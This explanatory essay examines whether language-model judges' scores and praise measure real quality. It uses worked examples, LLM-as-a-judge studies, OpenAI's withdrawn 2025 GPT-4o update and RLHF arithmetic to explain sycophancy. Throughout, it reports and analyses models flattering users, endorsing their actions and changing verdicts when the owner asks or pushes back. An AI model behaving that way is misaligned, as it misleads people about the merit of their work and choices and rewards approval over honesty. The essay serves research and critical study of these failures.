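# Can a language model's praise be trusted? Model judgements of products and ideas, and AI-generated reviews

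## What it would take for a model's praise to count as evaluation

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer factual questions and give opinions. People ask them whether business plans, essays, product designs and draft papers are any good. Companies and researchers use them to score, rank, or accept and reject large numbers of items. A model used this way is a model judge (researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge").

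Typically, someone describes a product or pastes in a plan, asks for an opinion, and reads that it is excellent. Requests of this general kind are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that roughly 6% of sampled conversations sought advice on what to do next, and about a quarter of those concerned work and career. The praise can be badly misplaced. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users noticed how rarely it disagreed with them. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* recounts that when a user asked about a risky business idea, the model found a way to tell them they were right.

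A model first learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing. Its developers then train it on comparisons between answers, so that it produces more of the kind that people, or another model standing in for them, preferred. People often prefer agreeable answers. Both stages of training therefore make "This is an excellent plan" a likely reply. The praise may also be true, since the model has learned from thousands of plans and criticism of them, but the sentence alone doesn't show whether it is.

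What would settle it is an answer to four separate questions, which apply to a human critic just as well:

1. Is the average score right? A judge whose scores are higher on average than those of the people used for comparison shows leniency.
2. Does the score separate good from bad? A judge that uses only a narrow band of the scale, so that good and bad items get nearly the same score, shows rating compression. A related measure is ranking accuracy: how often the judge puts the better of two items first, whatever scores it gives them.
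3. Does the score stay the same whoever asks? A model that tells users what they want to hear shows sycophancy.
4. Does the score predict what happens later, such as sales, citations or repeat customers?

In measurement theory, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains, a measure has convergent validity if it correlates with other measures of the same thing, and predictive validity if it predicts relevant observable facts. Comparing a model's scores with human scores tests only convergent validity.

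### A worked example

Suppose people give each of five products a score out of ten, and 6 or more means "recommend". They recommend the tent and the radio. Three model judges then score the same products.

| Product | People | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C, a stranger asks | Judge C, the owner asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Lamp | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Chair | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
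| Tent | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Radio | 8 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Number recommended | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Judge A is lenient. It adds 2 to every human score, so it recommends the chair, which people found mediocre. But it puts all ten possible pairs in the right order, and anyone who knows the offset can subtract 2 to recover the human scores exactly.

Judge B is slightly less generous than Judge A on average (1.8 points too high, against 2). Its problem is that it scores every product 6 or 7, so it recommends all five, including the kettle. Of the ten pairs, it orders five correctly, ties four and gets one backwards (the lamp above the chair). Subtracting its average error doesn't help, because every score then falls below the cut-off of 6 and it recommends nothing. Raising the cut-off to 7 still lets the lamp through, so no cut-off selects only the tent and the radio.

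Yet Judge B's scores correlate with the human ones at 0.57, which many people would call respectable. Pearson's correlation, the usual measure, starts from how far each score lies from that judge's own average. For each product, we multiply the human distance by the model's, then add up the results and divide by a term for the spread of the two sets of scores, which gives 3.6 / √(32.8 × 1.2), or 0.57. Using each judge's own average removes differences in leniency, and dividing by the spread removes the difference between Judge B's one-point range and the wider human one. Most of the 0.57 also comes from one easy case, the kettle, without which the correlation drops to 0.23.

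A better test of praise is whether it changes a buyer's odds of getting a good product. Two of the five products deserve a recommendation, so a buyer choosing at random has a 40% chance of getting a good one. The chance rises to 67% among the products Judge A recommends but stays at 40% among Judge B's, so Judge B's recommendations don't help the buyer choose.

Judge C reproduces the human scores exactly, except that it adds 2 when the asker says "this is mine". Researchers who submitted the products themselves, without mentioning an owner, would find no fault in it, but the chair's maker would still be told that the chair deserves a recommendation. Only someone who knows who asked can correct the score by subtracting 2. The added points can also reverse a ranking: if a tent maker asks about their own tent and a rival's radio, the tent gets 9 and the radio 8, although the human scores are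 7 and 8.

These calculations don't measure later results. A model can agree perfectly with people that the chair is poor, and both will be wrong if it outsells everything else.

### The same faults in working judges

Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved much like Judge A in a test where the correct marks were known in advance. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had the model mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had written the answers to contain known points. On the 180 answers with usable marks, the model's totals correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals. But its errors were almost all too generous: it gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were absent and refused credit for 0.1% of those that were present. The correlation does not reveal this bias, which is what a person receiving praise most needs to know about.

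Offsets can be far larger than Zhu's, and they can be negative. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All twelve models' scores had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their averages ranged from 189 points below the human average to 30 above it. Using 100 human-scored essays to correct each model's average, the repair that works on Judge A, cut the typical error only from 191 points to 160, because the models also disagreed with people about particular essays.

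Judge B also has a fairly close counterpart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four competing answers to each of 5,000 chatbot requests out of 100. The scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. But GPT-5 used only about twenty distinct values, and two answers to the same request tied about 67% of the time. Choosing the top-scored answer captured just 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. Much of the 0.47 correlation arose because some requests drew better answers overall than others. Among answers to the same request, the correlation was 0.27, which is the relevant figure for someone comparing a plan with three alternatives.

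A judge can compress the scale and still rank things correctly, though. If it gave the five products 6.1, 6.3, 6.5, 6.7 and 6.8, it would recommend everything, yet its ranking would be perfect and simply stretching the scale would restore the human scores. The automated essay judge Jev Choice, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), comes closer to this case. It compressed the scale but ranked essays about as well as a single human rater did (correlations of 0.481 and 0.483). The position of the narrow band also matters, because a judge that cannot tell things apart will seem enthusiastic if its scores all fall just above the bar for "good". *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) describes earlier findings that model judges' scores cluster towards the middle of the scale. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested model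 judges on research hypotheses and found that the scores clustered in the upper middle.

Anthropic's study offers suggestive evidence of Judge C's fault. An automatic grader checked, among other things, whether Claude praised ideas in proportion to their merit and held its position when challenged. It found sycophantic behaviour in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not. Conversations with pushback may differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of pressure. Still, a user's annoyance is not evidence about the plan, so a sound judge wouldn't change its verdict because of it.

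Steadiness alone is not enough, since a judge that gives everything a 7 is perfectly steady. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven model judges on small edits to a text, some of which changed only its style and others what it claimed. In the high-stability comparison, the judges scored 0.945 for keeping their judgements steady when they should and 0.319 for changing them when they should. Agreement between models is not enough either. The two small models in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) correlated with each other at 0.53 but with human raters at only 0.28 and 0.34, so a second chatbot may just repeat the first one's error.

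Even so, published validation studies often lead with a correlation. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that compared model and expert scores, and found a median correlation of 0.69. It treats correlation and agreement on the actual labels as measuring different things. A correlation of 0.69 is decent evidence that a judge orders items somewhat as experts do, but it doesn't show how many bad items the judge also praised.

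### Human scores as a yardstick

Most of these tests measure a model against people's judgements, and people disagree. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and that one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. Drawing lots at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35%, so their decisions were not purely random. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses public review scores from nine years of ICLR, another large conference, and estimates that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers.

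The two NeurIPS committees' initial scores correlated at 0.575, almost the same as Judge B's figure. The committees spread papers across the scale and did better than chance, whereas Judge B recommended everything, so the same correlation can come from noisy evaluation or from recommendations that carry no information. Under the standard assumption that the two committees are interchangeable, even a judge that matched the long-run average opinion of all reviewers would correlate with any one committee at no more than the square root of the correlation between committees. The committees' final scores correlated at 0.586, which puts that ceiling near 0.77, so a model at 0.6 may be closer to the best possible result than it looks.

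The choice of human raters also matters. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's ratings of 1,600 news summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker agreed well with the rest of the group (about 0.62), so they weren't answering at random, but their ratings varied with the article being summarised and hardly at all with which system had written the summary. Narayanan doesn't show which panel was right, and the two followed different procedures, but a claim that a model agrees with humans means very little unless it specifies which humans. Agreement also varies with the task. The judge in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) correlated with human consensus at 0.58 on image generation and 0.16 on inventing acronyms.

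People are also lenient, especially in public. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) attributes at least 35–45% of a sharp rise in feedback scores on an online marketplace to raters applying lower standards. Raters were candid while their feedback was private, and scores began to inflate once it became public. *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market* (Janssen and Ribar, 2025) found milder inflation on the wine platform Vivino, where the average rating rose from 3.67 to 3.86 out of 5 between 2014 and 2020 while the ratings predicted from the reviews' text stayed flat.

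This makes leniency awkward to measure, because it is always relative to someone else's ratings. Janssen and Ribar cite a finding that almost 90% of UberX trips get five stars. A model that gave every driver five stars would closely match those passengers on average but be useless for choosing a driver.

### Judgements and reports of experience

So far "score" has meant a judgement that anyone can make from a description. A person or a model can read about a kettle and say it seems expensive for its size, or read a plan and say it ignores its competitors. The four questions apply to such statements whether a person or a model makes them, and a model might do well on all four.

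Many product reviews also report the reviewer's experience. Janssen and Ribar quote a Vivino reviewer who reports that a wine opened up after half an hour, with tobacco giving way to fruit. Such reports are valuable because, as Janssen and Ribar note, buyers can evaluate some products only after purchase. A model can repeat a report from a person who drank the wine, or it can make one up. The made-up report might carry the same star rating that an honest drinker would have given, and so pass every numerical test above, even though the event it describes never took place.

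## The case for using model judgements in place of human ones

The best-known argument for model judges comes from a study of chatbot answers, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues called human evaluation the gold standard for measuring what people prefer, but also "exceptionally slow and costly". They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) says model judges have since spread for the same reason, because human evaluation is good but expensive and hard to scale.

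Using a model instead of people saves a lot of money and time. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, judged about 5,000 separate points in roughly 14 minutes for under $2.

People who hold this view add that human raters are flawed too. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) cite decades of research finding that managers hardly ever use the bottom of the scale in staff appraisals. Of the ten sets of five-point appraisals they plot, none has more than 2% of staff in the lowest grade or more than 9% in the lowest two. One firm gave 81% of its staff the middle grade. On this view, a model should be compared with whoever would otherwise do the job, who may be busy or reluctant to offend, rather than with a careful, impartial expert.

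### What the 80% meant

Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare the answers in pairs. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, and its preference counted only if it was the same both times. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 and a person chose the same winner 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two people.

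Those percentages exclude every comparison in which either side called a tie or GPT-4's choice changed with the order of the answers. This removes 36% of the comparisons used to measure agreement between GPT-4 and people. Including the excluded comparisons lowers agreement to 66% between GPT-4 and people, and 63% between two people. Agreement also rose with the difference in quality between the two models being compared, from about 70% when they were similar to nearly 100% when one was far better.

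GPT-4 is now history, but other researchers have repeated the test. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 later models on the same data, including the leading models of April 2026. With ties excluded, these still agreed with people 79–85% of the time. Norman and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

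A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 21 models scored between 0.38 and 0.51, which sounds much worse than 85%.

Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. With three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie), chance agreement is about one third, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The 2023 figure with ties included, 66%, gives 0.49, so most of the drop seems to come from putting the ties back in. Two people agreed 63% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.45 by the same calculation. These figures still support the claim that a model agrees with a person about as well as another person does, but agreement is not very high in either case.

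Newer models have hardly improved on this. GPT-4o, from 2024, has a kappa of 0.451 on these questions, and GPT-5.4, from 2026, has 0.457. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items labelled for objective correctness, the same two models score 0.309 and 0.606, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 96% right. Models have become much better at judging whether answers are correct, but they have less room to improve at matching people's preferences, because people disagree with each other.

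Using a better model also doesn't guarantee more agreement with every group of people. Narayanan tested judges of increasing size on the same news summaries. The correlation with experts was 0.13 for the smallest judge and 0.55 for the largest, which had 64 times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). The correlation with crowdworkers stayed near zero at every size.

### Chief executives, job applicants and typists

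Rilke and Sliwka compared a model with fallible human raters more directly. They gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, three rating tasks with increasingly solid evidence.

In the first test, Rilke and Sliwka gave the model only the name and company of a chief executive from the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and asked it to rate that person's performance in 2024. On a scale from 1 ("unsatisfactory") to 5 ("outstanding"), the model gave 61% of executives a 3, 37% a 4 and none a 1. The researchers then changed the scale so that 1 meant the worst fifth of S&P 500 chief executives, 2 the next fifth, and so on. By definition, 20% belong in each group, but the model put 0.2% in the bottom group and 3.4% in the next. When the model rated five executives together, the scores spread out more and the average rose slightly, but it still put only 0.8% in the bottom fifth.

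These results closely resemble managers' own appraisals. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned the pattern from human writing about performance and leaders, which is mostly positive. If so, replacing managers with a model would save money here but would not make the ratings more honest.

For the second task, the researchers had GPT-5-mini write short applications for three junior jobs at five set levels of quality. A separate copy of the model, which was not given the levels, then rated them. On the ordinary scale its ratings were lenient again, and it mostly gave the worst applications a 2 or a 3. But when the researchers asked for ratings in fifths and gave the model five applications at once, it put close to 20% in each fifth.

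The model can meet the quota and still put applications in the wrong groups. When it rated applications one at a time on the ordinary scale, its ratings differed from the intended quality by 0.75 levels on average. Rating five together cut this to 0.51, while switching to fifths made almost no difference. The test was easy, because the same model had written the applications and the differences in quality were obvious. The published example of a bad application is a single run-on sentence, while the good one lists five software tools and a 15% improvement in forecasts.

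The third task reused an experiment that Kusterer and Sliwka published in 2024. Online workers typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page. Supervisors saw how many images a worker got right on one randomly chosen page, the average score for all workers (42.5%), and how widely scores varied. They then rated the worker by estimating the percentage he or she got right over all ten pages. Some supervisors were told that their rating would determine the worker's bonus, and they gave ratings 9.7 points higher than other supervisors did for the same page result.

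GPT-5-mini got the same information, and mentioning the bonus made no difference to its ratings. Allowing for how misleading each page was, its average error was 8.9 points smaller than the supervisors' without a bonus and 12.6 points smaller with one.

Its ratings came close to the Bayesian optimum, the best estimate that anyone could make from the information available. Suppose a worker got 3 out of 10 on the page. An estimate of 30% would take the page too seriously, since luck matters a lot with only ten images. An estimate of 42.5%, the average for everyone, would ignore the page altogether. The best estimate is somewhere in between:

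estimate = 42.5 + w × (page score − 42.5)

w = variance between workers / (variance between workers + variance from luck on the page)

The more reliable the page, the closer *w* is to 1 and the more the page counts. Workers' overall scores had a standard deviation of 15.5 points, and luck alone would shift the score on a ten-image page by about 15 points, so *w* should be about 0.5. The model's ratings followed this formula almost exactly with *w* at 0.525, which would give a worker who got 3 out of 10 a rating of about 36.

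Supervisors with no bonus at stake would have given that worker about 35 on average, which is nearly the same. But individual supervisors rated the same result very differently. Most of the model's advantage over them was consistency, and averaging several supervisors' ratings would have achieved much of that. Averaging would not have removed the extra 9.7 points that supervisors gave when a bonus was at stake.

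This is good evidence for using model judges when the relevant information is in front of them, which is when the model did best. IZA@LISER's *AI as the evaluator* (2026), a summary from the network that published the study, describes the right conditions as information that is "structured, comparable, and at least partly objective". In the typing task, the information was so complete that a one-line formula would have done as well as the model. Even there, the scale affected the results. When the researchers asked for grades from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding" instead of a percentage, the model put 56.5% of workers in the middle, presumably because the prompt didn't define "meets expectations".

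Asking a chatbot whether a kettle is good, given only its name, is much more like the chief-executive task. Giving it the return rates of the kettle and fifty rivals would be more like the typing task.

### Is a model as good as a second expert?

Research proposals are a harder case, because the judge can read the whole text but no number in it gives the answer. In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes proposals and used a model to score them. To check the scores, they had two human experts rate 50 proposals from nine systems on seven aspects of quality. The two experts' ratings correlated with each other at 0.56. The best three model judges correlated with the experts' average rating at 0.51 to 0.59, and the researchers concluded that model judges are a reasonable proxy for experts.

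The two figures aren't quite comparable, because an average of two experts' ratings contains less noise than one expert's ratings and is therefore easier to correlate with. If a third expert resembled the first two, we would expect their correlation with the average to be 0.56 / √((1 + 0.56) / 2), or about 0.63. The best model falls slightly short of that. But with only 50 proposals, the true value behind a measured correlation of 0.56 could easily be anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.73, so the gap may be due to chance.

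Results on other tasks are mixed. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often each judge chose exactly the rounded average level given by human raters. They did the same for each human rater, using the average of the other raters. The table shows the best of three inexpensive language models on each task.

| What the judges rated | Single human rater | Best of three models |
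|---|---|---|
| Language learners' essays | 51.4% | 29.8% |
| Single chatbot replies | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| Whole chatbot conversations | 64.9% | 56.9% |
| Replies in chats about a topic | 61.7% | 65.6% |
| Replies in chats with an invented persona | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Long answers to everyday questions | 55.4% | 71.6% |

The models' large win on long answers is less impressive because a rule that checked only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer scored 68.1%. The models did worst on the essays because they scored more harshly than the human raters, who put 36% of their scores in the top two levels. None of these models put more than 4.2% there. On news summaries, too, a single expert agreed with the other experts better than Narayanan's largest judge agreed with the panel (0.76 against 0.55), although the experts had seen each other's earlier scores, which probably raised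 their agreement.

"As good as a second expert" is therefore about right for some tasks and wrong for others.

### From second opinion to substitute

Even if a model matched a second expert, it might not be able to replace the experts, because a correlation doesn't show two things that matter.

One is leniency. On relevance, Liu and colleagues' main judge gave all nine systems that used the same underlying model average scores between 94 and 99.4 out of 100. The proposals may all have been highly relevant, since every system had received the same problem to solve, or the judge may have been lenient. We can't determine which from the judge's correlation with the experts' ratings, just as we couldn't detect Judge A's leniency that way. Supporters of model judges can reply that a sample of human scores is enough to correct consistent leniency, though some people would still have to provide those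 scores.

The other problem is shared error, which is harder to fix. A second judge is useful partly because they make different mistakes from the first. If two judges' errors are independent, averaging their scores reduces the typical error by 29%, and averaging ten judges' scores reduces it by 68%. If the errors correlate at 0.65, the reduction is only 9% with two judges and never exceeds 19%, however many are added.

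Models' errors do seem to be this similar. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picks. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions. Measured against human ratings, the errors of two typical models from different companies correlated at about 0.65. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because any mistake in a human rating counts as an error for both models.

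Rao and Callison-Burch found that models used as judges also tend to make the same errors. When Jev, a specialised judging model, was most confident and wrong, the three language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Combining the judges into a jury never clearly beat the best single judge.

Shared errors can also produce undeserved praise. Kim and colleagues graded models by comparing their answers with another model's. This overrated models weaker than the one used for grading, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever both models had made the same mistake. Someone who drafts a business plan with one chatbot and asks another to assess it may get undeserved praise for the same reason.

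Model judges can explain their judgements, which Zheng and colleagues count as a second advantage alongside low cost. When people had disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgement. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better. But *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* warns that models' output often looks coherent and plausible even when it is wrong, and that models often mix up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Most of the questions were open-ended and had no reference answer, so the 34% could reflect better judgement or mere persuasion.

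Supporters can fairly reply that people share errors too. The crowdworkers in Narayanan's data agreed with each other, yet the three experts predicted their ratings no better than the model did. But a handful of raters affects only one project, while a popular model may judge the same person's work everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, independently of each other, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those were presumably weak applicants whom any competent recruiter would have turned down. For the rest, applying elsewhere was little help, because the next employer's model was likely to make the same mistake.

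## The case that models praise by default

Critics of model judges argue that a verdict depends on the person asking, while supporters assume it depends on the thing being judged. In *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking a model for feedback on a poem. The model praises the poem, then agrees that it is trash when Illingworth says so. The poem is the same both times, so at least one verdict must be based on something else.

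The most persuasive version of this view is that models can judge work accurately but praise it when its owner asks. GPT-4 agreed with graduate students about chatbot answers, and GPT-5-mini estimated typists' accuracy better than their supervisors did. But in those tests, researchers submitted other people's work, while the person who asks a chatbot whether a business plan is any good has usually written it. A model could pass all of those tests and still behave like Judge C, which scored products accurately until the owner asked.

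A model could also praise everybody, as Judge B did, regardless of who is asking. Both habits make praise less informative, but the evidence for each is different.

### How training can reward flattery

Flattery can come out of training even if nobody intends it. The process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out its steps. Developers use people's choices between pairs of replies to train a reward model, which gives any reply a single score. In the simplest version, the scores have to fit this rule:

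chance that people prefer reply A to reply B = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give σ(0) = 0.5, and the chance approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Training can amplify a slight preference for flattery. Suppose people see a frank reply and a flattering one that is otherwise just as good, and they choose the flattering one 55% of the time. The reward model will score the flattering reply about 0.2 higher, because the logistic function σ(0.2) is about 0.55. If the chatbot flatters in 10% of its replies before this stage, and the penalty for departing from that earlier behaviour has a strength of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by e^(0.2/0.1), or about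 7.4. The share of flattering replies then rises from 10% to 45%. With half the penalty, it rises to 86%.

These numbers are invented, and real replies also differ in other ways, such as accuracy and length. But if replies that endorse the user's view tend to score higher, training will produce more endorsement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* is about endorsing false beliefs, but the same arithmetic applies to praising weak plans. Raters could prevent this by marking down undeserved praise, but they would first have to work out that the plan is weak, which takes more effort than noticing that a reply is pleasant.

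In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) checked whether people have this preference. In existing data, people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic reply over a correct one. The researchers also tested five chatbots on four kinds of task, and all five were sycophantic. In the most relevant task, giving feedback on a text, the chatbots were more positive about the same text when the user said they liked it and more negative when the user said they disliked it. This is almost exactly Judge C's fault. The five chatbots are now obsolete, so the result shows how early the problem appeared but is little evidence of its size today.

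More recent work suggests that preference training isn't the only cause. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families, saved at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version with any later training did drop answers this way. For some of these versions, the only later training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good example replies, so the habit can appear before preference training. The example replies might be one source, since developers sometimes use existing models to write them, and a new model could learn the habit from an older model's replies.

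Yao and colleagues also found that when the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. If the same is true of opinions about plans, a model's backing down under pressure isn't evidence that it was unsure.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of training going wrong in this way is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering things like correctness, helpfulness and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' feedback can favour agreeable answers,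 so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests used to decide on the release measured it. Users' approval is a poor test for flattery because users like being flattered. OpenAI went with the users' reactions over the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

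This isn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. The account is also evidence against the idea that flattery is inevitable. If the main reward signal was restraining sycophancy before the changes, then training can reduce flattery as well as increase it, depending on what developers reward.

### Taking the user's side

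Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models approve of what users have done. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, either in popular replies on the forum site Reddit or in newspaper advice columns. GPT-4o then labelled each reply, and the researchers calculated:

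endorsement rate = replies that clearly approve / (replies that clearly approve + replies that clearly disapprove)

The article, in *Science*, is best known for finding that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than people did. People's endorsement rate on the advice requests was 39%, so the phrase could mean that the models' rate was about 58% (49% higher) or 88% (49 percentage points higher).

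The headline figure of 49 is a difference in percentage points. The chart in the article labels each model with its difference from the rate at which humans affirmed the user's view, which was 39% for the advice requests and 0% for a second set of questions. Nothing can be 49% higher than zero, so the figures for the second set must be in points. On the first set, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the models ranged from 38 to 55 points above the human rate and averaged 48 points above it, or about 87%. The gap on the second set was 51 points, and the headline figure is presumably the average of the two, weighted by the number of questions. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a model as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's view, which makes the gap sound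 much smaller than it was.

The 87% covers only replies that clearly took a side, roughly 885 of the 3,027 for a typical model. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), also reports results that include the other replies. Nearly all the models still approved more often than people did, but on the strictest count Qwen and one Mistral model did not.

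The second set consisted of 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly in a dispute. The models cleared the user in 51% of cases on average, from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. The human rate was 0% because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong. Another group of people would have cleared some of these users, though Cheng and colleagues say their findings hold up when they use crowdworkers' judgements instead. A harder problem is that the set contains no innocent users, so it can't show whether a model distinguishes them from guilty ones. A model that cleared half of the guilty users and nearly all of the innocent ones would be lenient, but its verdicts would still give users some information.

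The models are also old by now. Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

### Why users don't correct it

Users seem to like flattery, so training on their ratings is unlikely to remove it. Cheng and colleagues tested how users react to flattery in three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the approving version rated how right they had been about one point higher on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They rated the approving version's replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to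 use it again.

The experiment had no neutral version, so part of the difference may come from people reacting against a chatbot that called them unjustified. Users didn't seem to notice the bias. In their written comments, 7% of those who talked to the approving version described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who talked to the disapproving version.

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), an article in Korean, reports a smaller experiment that did include an ordinary chatbot. Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots: one that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed answers. The ordinary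 chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

Hall and Hart didn't test whether anyone learned more or later made a better decision, and each person had only one conversation, about one kind of problem. But the result for the ordinary chatbot is useful evidence about default behaviour, because nobody had told it to agree.

People tend to choose the agreeable chatbot even after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave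 the most useful advice. So people who can compare chatbots may know that the one they like doesn't give the best advice, but a thumbs-up rating doesn't record that distinction.

Flattery can mislead even a careful user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers someone who updates their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, but whose chatbot keeps supplying evidence that fits what they already think. This person becomes more and more certain without getting any closer to the truth, because they treat that evidence as a fair sample. Asking the same chatbot five times whether a plan is good could have the same effect.

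### Praise measured against merit

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured praise for people's work directly, rather than approval of their actions, and compared it with what the work deserved. How much praise work deserves depends partly on who did it. A five-year-old deserves "Great job" for solving a simple sum, but an engineer doesn't.

Their measure begins with the observed praise, *P*. A model goes through a reply sentence by sentence, picks out praise for the user, and rates its strength from 0 to 1. "That's correct" gets a very low rating, while "That's an exceptionally insightful observation" gets a high one. *P* is the total. The warranted praise, *W*, depends on the quality of the user's contribution, *V*, and the ability we would expect of that person, *E*, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

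W = α · σ(β₀ + β · (V − E))

excess praise = max(0, P − W)

The better the contribution is for that person, the more praise it warrants, up to a limit of α. Because of the max, too little praise counts as zero excess, so the formula measures flattery but not harshness. Vennemeyer and colleagues calculate the excess separately for praise of the person, their effort and the result, then combine the three.

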